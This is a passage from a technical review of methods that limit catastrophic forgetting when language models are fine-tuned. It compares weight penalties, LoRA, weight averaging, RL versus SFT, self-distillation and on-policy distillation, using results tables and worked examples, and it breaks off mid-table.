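A developer can penalise the distance from the original weights without estimating how important each weight is. The L2 penalty adds up the squared changes, and the L1 penalty adds up their absolute sizes. If a thousand weights each move by 0.001, the L2 sum is 0.001 and the L1 sum is 1. If one weight moves by 1, both sums are 1. L2 therefore does little to discourage many small changes, which together can alter the model's behaviour, while L1 tends to leave most weights unchanged.

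Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) combines L1 with a cheap substitute for F. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, designed it for models that learn several tasks in turn by RL:

1. Train on the first task without a penalty.
2. In each weight matrix, find the weights that moved most, and add them to a protected set S.
3. On the next task, add the penalty (λ/|S|) · Σ |θ_i − θ_prev,i|, summed over S, where θ_prev holds the weights at the end of the previous task and |S| is the number of protected weights.
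4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later task.

The reasoning is that RL moves each weight along gradients of the log-probability, and F is the average square of those gradients, so weights with a high F should have moved further. The ranking is only approximate, because movement also depends on how well a weight's gradient lines up with the reward, but CPO needs neither old data nor extra gradients.

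Luo and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, in that order. The table gives the average accuracy on the five tasks, measured just after the model learned each one and again after it had learned the last.

| Method | Just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current prompts | 58.7 | 52.2 |
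| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO, protecting random weights | 69.2 | 56.2 |
| CPO with L2 in place of L1 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

CPO lost 2.4 points between the two measurements, while GSPO lost 14.1. CPO needed both the ranking by movement and the L1 penalty to keep its loss this small. The average score on eleven other benchmarks was 59.5 before training, 50.9 after GSPO and 64.3 after CPO. CPO raised this average despite a 28% drop on questions about real-world photographs, from 68.2 to 49.4, which was larger than the drop with GSPO.

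Kumar and colleagues later tested CPO on single tasks. They divided each run into three equal parts and penalised movement from one part to the next. On navigation, the smallest model learned more with CPO than with GSPO, and its largest drop on any benchmark with CPO was 23%. The 8-billion-parameter model's largest drops with CPO were 64.7% after medical training and 44.6% after puzzle training, both larger than with plain GRPO. Its average over all benchmarks still rose by 2% after puzzle training.

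This adaptation puts CPO at a disadvantage. The protected set starts empty, so the first third of the run has no penalty. The weights at the end of that third, including any damage already done, then become the new reference. But a developer who fine-tunes an existing model only once faces the same problem, since there is no earlier task from which to measure movement.

A smaller experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests a more general weakness. They trained a three-layer network to recognise clothing, then used RL to teach it to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. It still fell to about 18% with an L2 or CPO penalty, but holding the network's outputs steady on random inputs kept it at 86.4%.

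### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the form of the change instead of its size. Developers use it mainly to save memory. They freeze each original weight matrix W0 and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product they add to it:

W = W0 + γ · A · B.

If W0 is a d × k matrix, A is d × r and B is r × k, where r is the rank. The scale γ is fixed. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W0. B usually starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

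With a rank of 1, A is a single column a and B a single row b. For an input x, the low-rank change then adds γ · a · (b · x) to the layer's output. This is zero when b · x is zero, but otherwise it can be as large as training makes it. A low rank therefore limits the number of directions in which a layer can change, but not the size of the change. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studied a simplified mathematical model of attention, the part of a language model that combines information across tokens. It found signs of a threshold between forgetting and retention that depends on the size of the low-rank change, and of a second threshold that depends on the number of layers.

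Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, the best-known evidence that LoRA protects old abilities. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics and measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. After instruction tuning on code, that average was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64. LoRA also learned less at the ranks most developers use. Its best HumanEval scores were 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes over the data, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less.

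LoRA did not have this advantage in mathematics, where at rank 256 it forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. When Biderman and colleagues trained on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad collection of instructions and conversations that is more relevant to helpfulness, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

Later studies found cases in which LoRA learned less and still forgot. Their set-ups differ in ways that probably matter.

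| Study | Model | Learning rate | Measure of forgetting | LoRA against full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues, code | 7 billion parameters, text | Tuned for each method | Three multiple-choice tests | Learned less at low ranks, forgot less |
| Marek and colleagues, mathematics | 205 million, text | The same small rate for all | Loss on pretraining text | Learned less, forgot more |
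| Kumar and colleagues, navigation | 2 billion, images and text | Tuned | Worst of ten benchmarks | Neither learned the task; LoRA forgot about half as much |

Marek and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method. LoRA often needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so this may have put it at a disadvantage. Their result still shows that weak learning doesn't guarantee retention. Kumar and colleagues found a starker example, in which LoRA raised navigation accuracy only from 3.5% to 3.9% but the counting score fell from 82.5 to 68.8. In another of their runs, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to solve 90.5% of the puzzles with LoRA but lost 38.2% of its counting score.

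Too high a learning rate can also remove LoRA's advantage. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA generally forgot less, even when both methods fitted the new data equally well. But in a test on RoBERTa, a small language model, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at large learning rates. The ranking can depend on the dataset too. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning on one dataset (6.6 points versus 5.3) and less on another (0.4 versus 2.7).

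*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) introduces LaLoRA, which adds an importance penalty to LoRA. It estimates importance much as EWC does but penalises only the small added matrices. LaLoRA kept scores on old tasks about 4 percentage points higher than plain LoRA did. Estimating importance from a broader set of substitute data reduced forgetting further, so developers still have to choose examples of what to protect.

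### Averaging the original and trained weights

Weight averaging leaves training alone. Once it is over, the developer mixes the weights from before and after:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ0 + α · θ.

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fully trained one. The developer averages the two models' weights rather than their answers, so the result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either of them.

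A simple case shows why the average can be better than either model. Suppose that moving from θ0 to θ lowers the target loss from 1 to 0 and raises the retention loss from 0 to 1, and that each loss grows with the square of the distance from its own best point. At α = 0.5, both losses are 0.25, so the averaged model keeps three quarters of the improvement with only a quarter of the damage. Adding an L2 penalty during training could reach the same point, but that would take a new run for each λ, whereas one finished run is enough to test every α. The argument fails if the losses are not bowl-shaped in this way between the two models.

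Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared weight averaging with other remedies for forgetting when a model is trained to be helpful and harmless. They started from a version of OpenLLaMA-3B already tuned on conversations. In each of several rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined.

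Lin and colleagues tried early stopping, L1 and L2 penalties, LoRA, distillation from the original model, and a moving average of the weights during training. All of these reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. Averaging the weights after training gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them. In runs with PPO, this averaging also beat KL penalties with β between 0.05 and 0.2.

The comparison with replay was closer. Even with up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, replay beat averaging only on reading comprehension, and did worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text covered too little of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens to represent every ability. Bethune and colleagues found that far smaller shares of replayed text protected well against forgetting, but they measured forgetting only by average loss.

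Lin and colleagues then divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time, leaving the others fully trained. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the scores on old tasks. They argue that early layers compute basic features, such as word representations, that both kinds of task can use, so combining the two models' features there helps both.

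Their layer-wise method, Heterogeneous Model Averaging, gives each group its own ratio:

θ_avg,k = (1 − α_k) · θ0,k + α_k · θ_k, with the α_k averaging α.

Here k is the group number. The method chooses the ratios by maximising the probability of high-reward answers that the trained model wrote. Keeping the average ratio fixed stops it from simply returning to the fully trained model. Three groups worked better than six or nine, probably because extra ratios let the method fit the reward too closely.

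On Zephyr-7B-β, an assistant trained with DPO, the layer-wise method raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. On a second assistant, the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%. The gains are small, and the paper gives no error margins. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which by their formula keeps only a fifth of the change that training made. They report that this setting doesn't reduce helpfulness, but it doesn't suit every task.

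Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a much harsher trade-off when they averaged the weights of the original 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with those of the version trained on navigation with GSPO. They tried nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. Navigation accuracy stayed below 20% up to α = 0.4, rose sharply around 0.5 and peaked at 71.5% at 0.6, compared with 78.7% for the fully trained model. At the peak, the largest drop on any other benchmark was about 10%, compared with 28% without averaging. Random anchors gave higher navigation accuracy and a smaller worst-case drop.

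The sudden rise may partly reflect the scoring, since a navigation answer is a sequence of directions and one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. If a route has eight steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it completes 17% of routes. At 95% per step, it completes 66%. A reward for helpfulness can reflect partial improvement, which may be why averaging lowered it so little in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Developers can also average several specialised models into one, which a later section compares with distillation from several teachers.

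## Training on the model's own answers

Developers can also change who writes the training answers. In RL, the model being trained writes them, which makes the data on-policy. Ordinary SFT uses off-policy answers, which come from any other source, such as people, a larger model or an old copy of the same model. Three teams reported in 2025 that RL causes less forgetting than SFT even without a retention loss, but they disagreed about why. If the reason is the on-policy data, supervised training on such data could also reduce forgetting.

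### How far each method moves the model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. The RL runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The SFT runs used mathematics and chemistry solutions written by larger models. To check whether the language model kept its earlier abilities, they used six tests of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and Python.

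On the Pareto frontiers, the RL models kept their scores on older tasks almost flat while improving on the new one. SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing older abilities. The loss was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop in older scores. Repeating the chemistry SFT runs on larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, produced the same trade-off.

Finding the cause took far more training runs than were practical with a language model, so the team used a small three-layer network instead. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different ways of labelling the images were equally correct. The team then trained the network on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

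Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL(π0 ‖ πθ), calculated on the new task's inputs. The curve was the same for RL and for SFT with either of two sets of labels. For this and other measures of change, the table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
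| Weight change, weighted by importance as in EWC | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Forward KL had an R² of 0.71 in the language models. The weight-based measures did much worse in the small network, which is a reason to be cautious about penalizing weight changes.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the suggestion that RL forgets less because it changes few weights. They found that RL changed few weights only because the low-precision number format rounded many of its tiny updates to zero. With a more precise format, RL changed many more weights, and the models performed identically.

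### Why sampling favours nearby solutions

In the earlier example, a prompt has one wrong answer, A, and two right ones, B and C. The original model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. Many policies always answer this prompt correctly, but some are further from the original model than others.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL(πθ ‖ π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
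| Right answers keep their odds | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

Keeping the odds between the two right answers unchanged multiplies both their probabilities by 2.5, and the divergence is ln 2.5. SFT on demonstrations that always show C trains the model toward the last row, where the divergence is ln 10.

RL tends towards the middle row because the model writes B three times as often as C. If training keeps only the correct samples, B makes up 0.75 of them and C makes up 0.25. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this distribution has the lowest KL(πθ ‖ π0) of all distributions that are always right. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the closest always-right policy that the model can represent. They call this tendency RL's razor.

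Real training departs from the proof's assumptions, which are that each update fits the filtered samples almost exactly and that the possible policies form a family with a convenient geometry. A neural network's policies generally don't form such a family. In a model with one logit per answer, an ordinary gradient step raises B's logit three times as much as C's, because B is sampled three times as often. The odds then shift in B's favour, which is consistent with the loss of rare solutions that pass@k often reveals after RL.

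The proof also uses the opposite direction of KL from the forgetting law. The law uses KL(π0 ‖ πθ), which is infinite for both always-right policies because they give A zero probability. If both policies still gave A 0.04, the one that kept the odds between B and C would have a forward KL of 1.27 nats, and one that gave C 0.95 and B 0.01 would have 2.42. Both directions rank these policies in the same order, and for any fixed probability of A, both are lowest when the odds between B and C are unchanged. The two directions can disagree in other cases, so the proof supports the law but doesn't establish it.

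To test whether RL itself was necessary, the team ran SFT on labels chosen to be correct while staying close to the original network's behavior. For each digit image, they drew the labels from the distribution over correct labels closest to the network's own. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than RL at the same accuracy and had the best trade-off of any method in the study. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. The choice of answers therefore mattered more than the algorithm. Nobody can calculate the oracle distribution for open-ended text, because that would require the probability of every acceptable answer.

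### Two directions of KL, with one peak or two

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues start from a different puzzle. If π* is the policy that training aims for, the SFT loss on answers sampled from π* is

L_SFT = KL(π* ‖ πθ) + H(π*),

where H(π*), the entropy of π*, doesn't depend on the model being trained. SFT therefore minimises forward KL to the target. RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL to its own optimum. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering, because it penalises a model for missing anything the target produces, and reverse KL mode-seeking, because it lets the model settle on one peak of the target. That suggests that RL should forget more, which is the opposite of what experiments find.

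Chen and colleagues resolved the puzzle with simulations in which an answer is a number. The target distribution has a tall peak at −3, which stands for old knowledge, and a smaller one at 3.5, which stands for the new task. In one simulation, the model is a single bell curve that starts near the old peak and can reach the new one only by leaving or stretching away from the old one. By the time it had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL, which corresponds to SFT, and 0.70 under reverse KL, so SFT forgot slightly less in this case.

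In the other simulation, the model started with two bell curves, one near the old peak and one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first almost untouched. Forward KL stretched the second curve towards the new data and then took probability from the first, so the model lost 0.12 of the old overlap for the same gain. A lower learning rate prevented this loss, but the model then didn't reach the new peak.

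Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-curve model because they already produce many kinds of output. But when the team moved the new peak further from the second curve in the simulation, reverse KL began to damage the old peak too.

### Separating the data from the rest of RL

GRPO also differs from SFT in its group scoring and, usually, its KL penalty, so Chen and colleagues removed each feature separately. Without the penalty, the balance of gain and drop stayed about the same in every case except Llama models trained on instruction following. To remove the group scoring, they replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE simply raises the probability of correct samples.

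The SFT answers in the table came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A negative drop means that older scores rose.

| Model and target task | SFT: gain | Drop | REINFORCE: gain | Drop | GRPO: gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
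| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO, but it forgot far less than SFT. When Qwen was trained on Countdown, REINFORCE learned slightly more than SFT, so learning less can't explain the lower forgetting in every case.

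SFT also made the model less helpful in ordinary chat. The original Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, the chat test. It won 23.5% after SFT on instruction following, 11.6% after SFT on MMLU and none after SFT on Countdown. Training on another model's solutions to Countdown's number puzzles had apparently left it unable to answer chat requests in a usable way. After RL on the same three tasks, the model won between 41.2% and 43.1%.

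### A rival explanation from Lai and colleagues

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, used either SFT or GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. Forgetting, measured as the average fall from each task's best score to its final one, was 10.4 points for SFT and 2.3 for GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the score fell from 47.5 to 30.6 after SFT and rose to 48.3 after GRPO.

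These runs don't control for how much each method learned. SFT used ten times GRPO's learning rate and ended at 62.2% on questions about medical images, compared with 41.3% for GRPO. GRPO still finished with the higher average over all seven tasks, at 60.0% compared with 54.0% for SFT.

GRPO learns nothing from prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. SFT pushes the model towards the given answer on those prompts too, and Lai and colleagues argue that these extra pushes disturb older knowledge. Two teams that responded to the 2025 version of the paper describe its explanation differently. Chen and colleagues took it to be about how the algorithm computes an answer's relative score, and Shenfeld and colleagues took it to be about learning from wrong answers.

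Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of wrong answers on the chemistry task, with four training methods.

| Method | Source of answers | Trains on wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Current model | No | Low |
| SimPO, a preference loss related to DPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| SFT | Other models | No | High |

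Forgetting depended on the source of the answers. Learning from mistakes made little difference, which counts against the explanation as Shenfeld's team understood it.

The same result only partly rules out the explanation based on selective updates. REINFORCE updates on prompts the model has mastered, because every correct sample earns a reward of 1, and it still forgets little. So skipping mastered prompts can't be essential. But REINFORCE, like GRPO, makes no update when every answer is wrong, so the result doesn't show whether skipping those prompts helps.

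Two other results suggest that skipping the prompts a model fails is not enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues ran a form of SFT on correct answers from the original model, which also leaves out every prompt that the model failed, but it still caused heavy forgetting. When Lai and colleagues removed such prompts before GRPO began, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Their direct evidence for their explanation is a set of training curves on easy and hard prompts, which show how stably the model learns rather than what it forgets. They describe the explanation as empirically motivated and not formally proven.

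Their test without a KL penalty matched Chen's main result, since average accuracy on the seven tasks barely changed. But training became unstable on the last three tasks, and the team had to restart it several times. Without the penalty, the score on POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture, fell from 86.6 to 74.2 when the model reasoned before answering. With the penalty, it rose to 88.5. Dropping the penalty can therefore weaken abilities that the training tasks don't measure.

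### Fresh answers without reinforcement learning

If on-policy data are what matters, SFT should cause less forgetting when the model writes its own training answers. Chen and colleagues found that the effect depends on when the model writes them. In Self-SFT, the original model answers each prompt five times, and training uses the correct answers. In Iterative-SFT, the current model writes a new set of answers at the start of each epoch (a full pass over the prompts). Iterative-SFT matched or beat ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting on two Qwen models, whereas Self-SFT caused severe forgetting.

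Self-SFT's failure seems to conflict with the proof about RL's razor, because the original model's correct answers follow the distribution with the lowest KL(πθ ‖ π0) among those that give only correct answers. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on its own MMLU answers, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it trained on the larger model's answers. Its forward KL from the original reached 39 nats, compared with 4 for GRPO.

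The proof applies to a perfect fit to the whole distribution, while Self-SFT trains repeatedly on a handful of answers per prompt. SFT keeps raising the probability of those answers even when the original model already gave them the right probability. On fresh samples, these updates cancel on average, as they do for text sampled from the original model before any forgetting has begun. The learning rate for the small models was also high, which probably made the overshoot worse.

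Refreshing the answers once per epoch takes less compute than sampling at every step, because software can generate them in large batches. Chen and colleagues also saved the answers that a model wrote during a GRPO run and used them for SFT. The model trained this way learned slightly less than the one trained with GRPO and forgot slightly more. Both methods still require a way to recognise a correct answer, and for many requests to an assistant there isn't one.

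### Self-distillation from a demonstration

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, remove the need for a reward. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses the fact that a capable model can often do a task once its prompt contains an example. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. Here, the teacher and the student are the same model with different prompts:

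1. Take a prompt x and an expert's demonstration c.
2. Show the student only x, and let it write an answer.
3. Show the teacher x and c, and ask for a response of its own. Instead of letting it write, calculate its next-token probabilities at each position of the student's answer.
4. Change the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.
5. Move the teacher's weights a small way, between 1% and 5%, towards the student's, and repeat.

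Suppose a user asks about tomorrow's weather, and the student is about to name a software tool. The demonstration uses the "forecast" tool. With forward KL as the loss, the negative gradient for each token's logit is the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Push under SDFT | Push under SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "weather" | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.70 |
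| "forecast" | 0.20 | 0.65 | +0.45 | +0.80 |
| "map" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

SFT keeps raising the probability of "forecast" until it reaches 1, while SDFT stops at 0.65. SDFT also doesn't push the student's prediction wherever the demonstration leaves the teacher's prediction unchanged, so the expert's phrasing habits have less influence on the student. The student also trains on its own text, so the teacher corrects mistakes the student actually makes.

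In theory the loss is the reverse KL from student to teacher, but forward KL worked best in practice. The team shows that minimising the reverse KL is equivalent to RL in which each token's reward is ln(teacher's probability / student's probability), so the demonstration replaces a reward function.

This depends on the teacher being both competent and close to the original model. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems on its own and all of them when given the matching demonstration. The demonstration contains the answer, so the perfect score is limited evidence of competence, but the reasoning was also valid in all 50 cases that the team read. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations.

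### Results and costs of self-distillation

The table compares SDFT with SFT and with DFT, which weights each token by its probability. The older score averages the six tests used in *RL's Razor*.

| Method | Chemistry | Older | Tool use | Older | Medicine | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
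| DFT | 54.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT learned the most on every new task, and its average score on older tasks stayed within a point of the starting value. One score fell more than the average: after chemistry training, IFEval dropped from 74.3 to 66.8 with SDFT, compared with 35.3 with SFT. When one model learned all three tasks in turn, it kept its skill at the earlier ones with SDFT, while with SFT it lost each skill after moving to the next task.

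The team chose each method's settings only by its score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues showed that this can exaggerate forgetting from SFT. In their comparison, self-distillation was clearly ahead only when the developer would accept more forgetting.

SDFT also taught the model new facts. The team wrote questions about natural disasters from 2025, after the model's training data ended. The model answered 80% of them fully correctly after SFT and 89% after SDFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 80% and 98%. The teacher's prompt had to include both the source article and a worked answer. When it included only the article, the student scored 75% on the direct questions.

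Another test used Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before it answers and initially scored 31.2% on the medical questions. The demonstrations contained no reasoning, so SFT trained it to give shorter responses and lowered its score to 23.5%. SDFT raised the score to 43.7% and mostly preserved the length of its responses, because the teacher reasoned in the model's usual way.

On-policy sampling contributed to these gains. On tool use, training the student on saved text from the same teacher worked better than SFT but worse than SDFT. Results also depended on how quickly the teacher changed. A teacher frozen at the original weights gave weaker results, and one identical to the current student made training unstable.

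Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues report several limits:

- SDFT did worse than SFT on chemistry with a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from the examples in its prompt. It led by 4 points with 7 billion parameters and by 7 with 14 billion.
- Training took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long.
- The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had seen no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.
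- The method struggled to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step.

A base model that can't yet hold a conversation may be a poor teacher for helpfulness training, even with an example in its prompt, so SDFT looks better suited to adding skills to an existing assistant than to creating one.

### A theory of localised updates

In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) give a mathematical account of why self-distillation might preserve a model's ability to do earlier tasks. They represent reasoning as a walk through a network of states. Easy steps connect states in the same cluster, such as two ways of writing the same equation, and difficult steps lead from one cluster to another. A task is complete when the walk reaches the task's target cluster.

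In Uemura and Suzuki's theoretical model, the teacher's hint contains only the difficult steps on a correct path. They prove that self-distillation with this hint changes only the probabilities of steps out of the states in the hint. SFT on the full path changes the probabilities at every state along it, including those of easy steps that other tasks use differently. In their model, self-distillation on later tasks never lowers the probability of a difficult step that an earlier task taught.

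SFT has no such protection. Suppose an old task has ten correct paths, each with a probability of 0.09, so the model succeeds 90% of the time. If a new task conflicts with six of them, long SFT on the new task drives the probabilities of those six towards zero. The theorem then implies that the model can succeed on the old task at most about 36% of the time.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that related tasks may conflict over easy steps but never over the difficult steps identified in hints, which rules out the main way self-distillation could overwrite what the model knows. It also assumes that the pretrained model already handles the easy steps well. Self-distillation doesn't change how the model handles those steps, so it keeps the model's original mistakes on them, while SFT can correct them. If the model almost never reaches some state by itself, self-distillation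 needs much more training to teach it what to do there.

The two authors also trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability. Self-distillation kept the algebra performance, while SFT lost much of it. But they designed this version of self-distillation to match the theory, giving hints only at mistaken steps and capping how much a hint could change the teacher's output, so the result is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than for how ordinary SDFT performs. They also cite two studies in which self-distillation did worse than RL.

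### Where reinforcement learning does forget

*RL Forgets!*, the paper by Luo and colleagues that introduced CPO, provides the clearest counter-evidence. They point out that the image datasets in Lai's experiments were two to seven years older than the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar material. A model can keep such skills more easily because it is not learning them from scratch. Luo's team therefore chose five datasets from 2025 for which the model generally gave the correct answers lower probability. Its average accuracy on them was about 35% at the start.

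Average accuracy on these tasks fell by about 11 points with GRPO and about 22 with SFT between learning each task and the end of the sequence. The average on eleven other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 after GRPO and to 44.9 after SFT. GRPO lowered the score more than SFT did on two of these benchmarks. The score on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2 to 47.6 after GRPO and to 51.2 after SFT, and the POPE score fell from 87.2 to 83.7 after GRPO and to 84.6 after SFT.

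Shen and colleagues found that forgetting can also happen within the subject being trained. In mathematics and coding, the largest losses were on problems the model had solved only 10% to 25% of the time before RL. For logic puzzles, the largest losses were on problems it had never solved before RL. New or barely established skills therefore seem especially easy to lose.

RL can also train on old data, which *RL's Razor* did not cover. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes an off-policy RL method in which one model proposes actions, evaluates them and refines them. Training gradually weakened the model's ability to follow the instructions for these roles, and every run's score eventually fell to zero. KL penalties that kept the roles close to the original model prevented this collapse, but training for longer brought little further improvement.

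### Which claims survive

In these results, RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT, but it is not naturally immune to forgetting. Even in Luo's experiments, models trained with GSPO learned more than those trained with SFT and forgot less. The size of the difference in forgetting depends on how carefully researchers tune SFT. Joshi and colleagues eliminated it in one of Chen's test cases by tuning SFT better.

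The forgetting law describes a useful pattern within one experiment, but it doesn't give a threshold that a developer could apply to any task. Across their models, methods and datasets, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and the drop on other tasks (R² of only 0.27). Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown with GRPO produced a KL of 71 nats without lowering its scores on other tasks, while training a small Qwen model on MMLU with Self-SFT produced a KL of 3 nats and a 14-point drop. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that KL alone does not fully predict forgetting. In its test on science questions, RL preserved more of the groups of components that the original model used for earlier tasks, but learned the new task more slowly.

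Luo and colleagues show what a stronger guarantee would require. If K is the average KL(π_old ‖ πθ) per token on prompts from the old task, H is the maximum answer length and B is the range of possible rewards, then

loss of reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · K / 2).

If answers are 100 tokens long, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and K is 0.001 nats, the loss is at most 0.22. KL on the new task gives no such bound, because it can stay small while old behaviour changes. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger shift on the new task damages other abilities.

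On-policy data remain the best-supported explanation for why RL causes less forgetting. Changing the source of the answers affected how much models forgot in both Chen's and Shenfeld's experiments, while removing the KL penalty or the group scoring usually didn't. The model has to keep generating new answers as it trains, though, and even that isn't always enough. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robot models learned tasks in sequence by RL, but only with the combination of on-policy training, a large pretrained model and LoRA.

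## Using earlier checkpoints as teachers

Developers usually train an assistant in several stages and save a checkpoint at the end of each. The checkpoint from the end of a mathematics stage stays good at mathematics even if later stages weaken that ability in the model being trained. On-policy distillation lets developers use this checkpoint as a teacher. The current model writes answers, and the frozen teacher scores every token in them. SDFT is similar, but its teacher is better than the student because of a demonstration in its prompt rather than because it uses earlier weights.

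### A signal for every token

Training on one prompt takes four steps:

1. Take a prompt x from the earlier stage, and let the current model, the student, write an answer y.
2. Give the teacher the same prompt and answer, and calculate the probability it would have given each token.
3. For the t-th token, calculate Aₜ = ln( π_T(yₜ) / πθ(yₜ) ), where π_T is the teacher and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far.
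4. Change the student's weights to make tokens with a positive Aₜ more likely and tokens with a negative Aₜ less likely, in proportion to Aₜ.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives this formula for Aₜ, which replaces GRPO's group-based score. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, Aₜ is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probabilities are swapped, Aₜ is about −1.39.

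Suppose that three tokens could come next:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Signal when sampled | Average push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | +1.39 | +0.16 |
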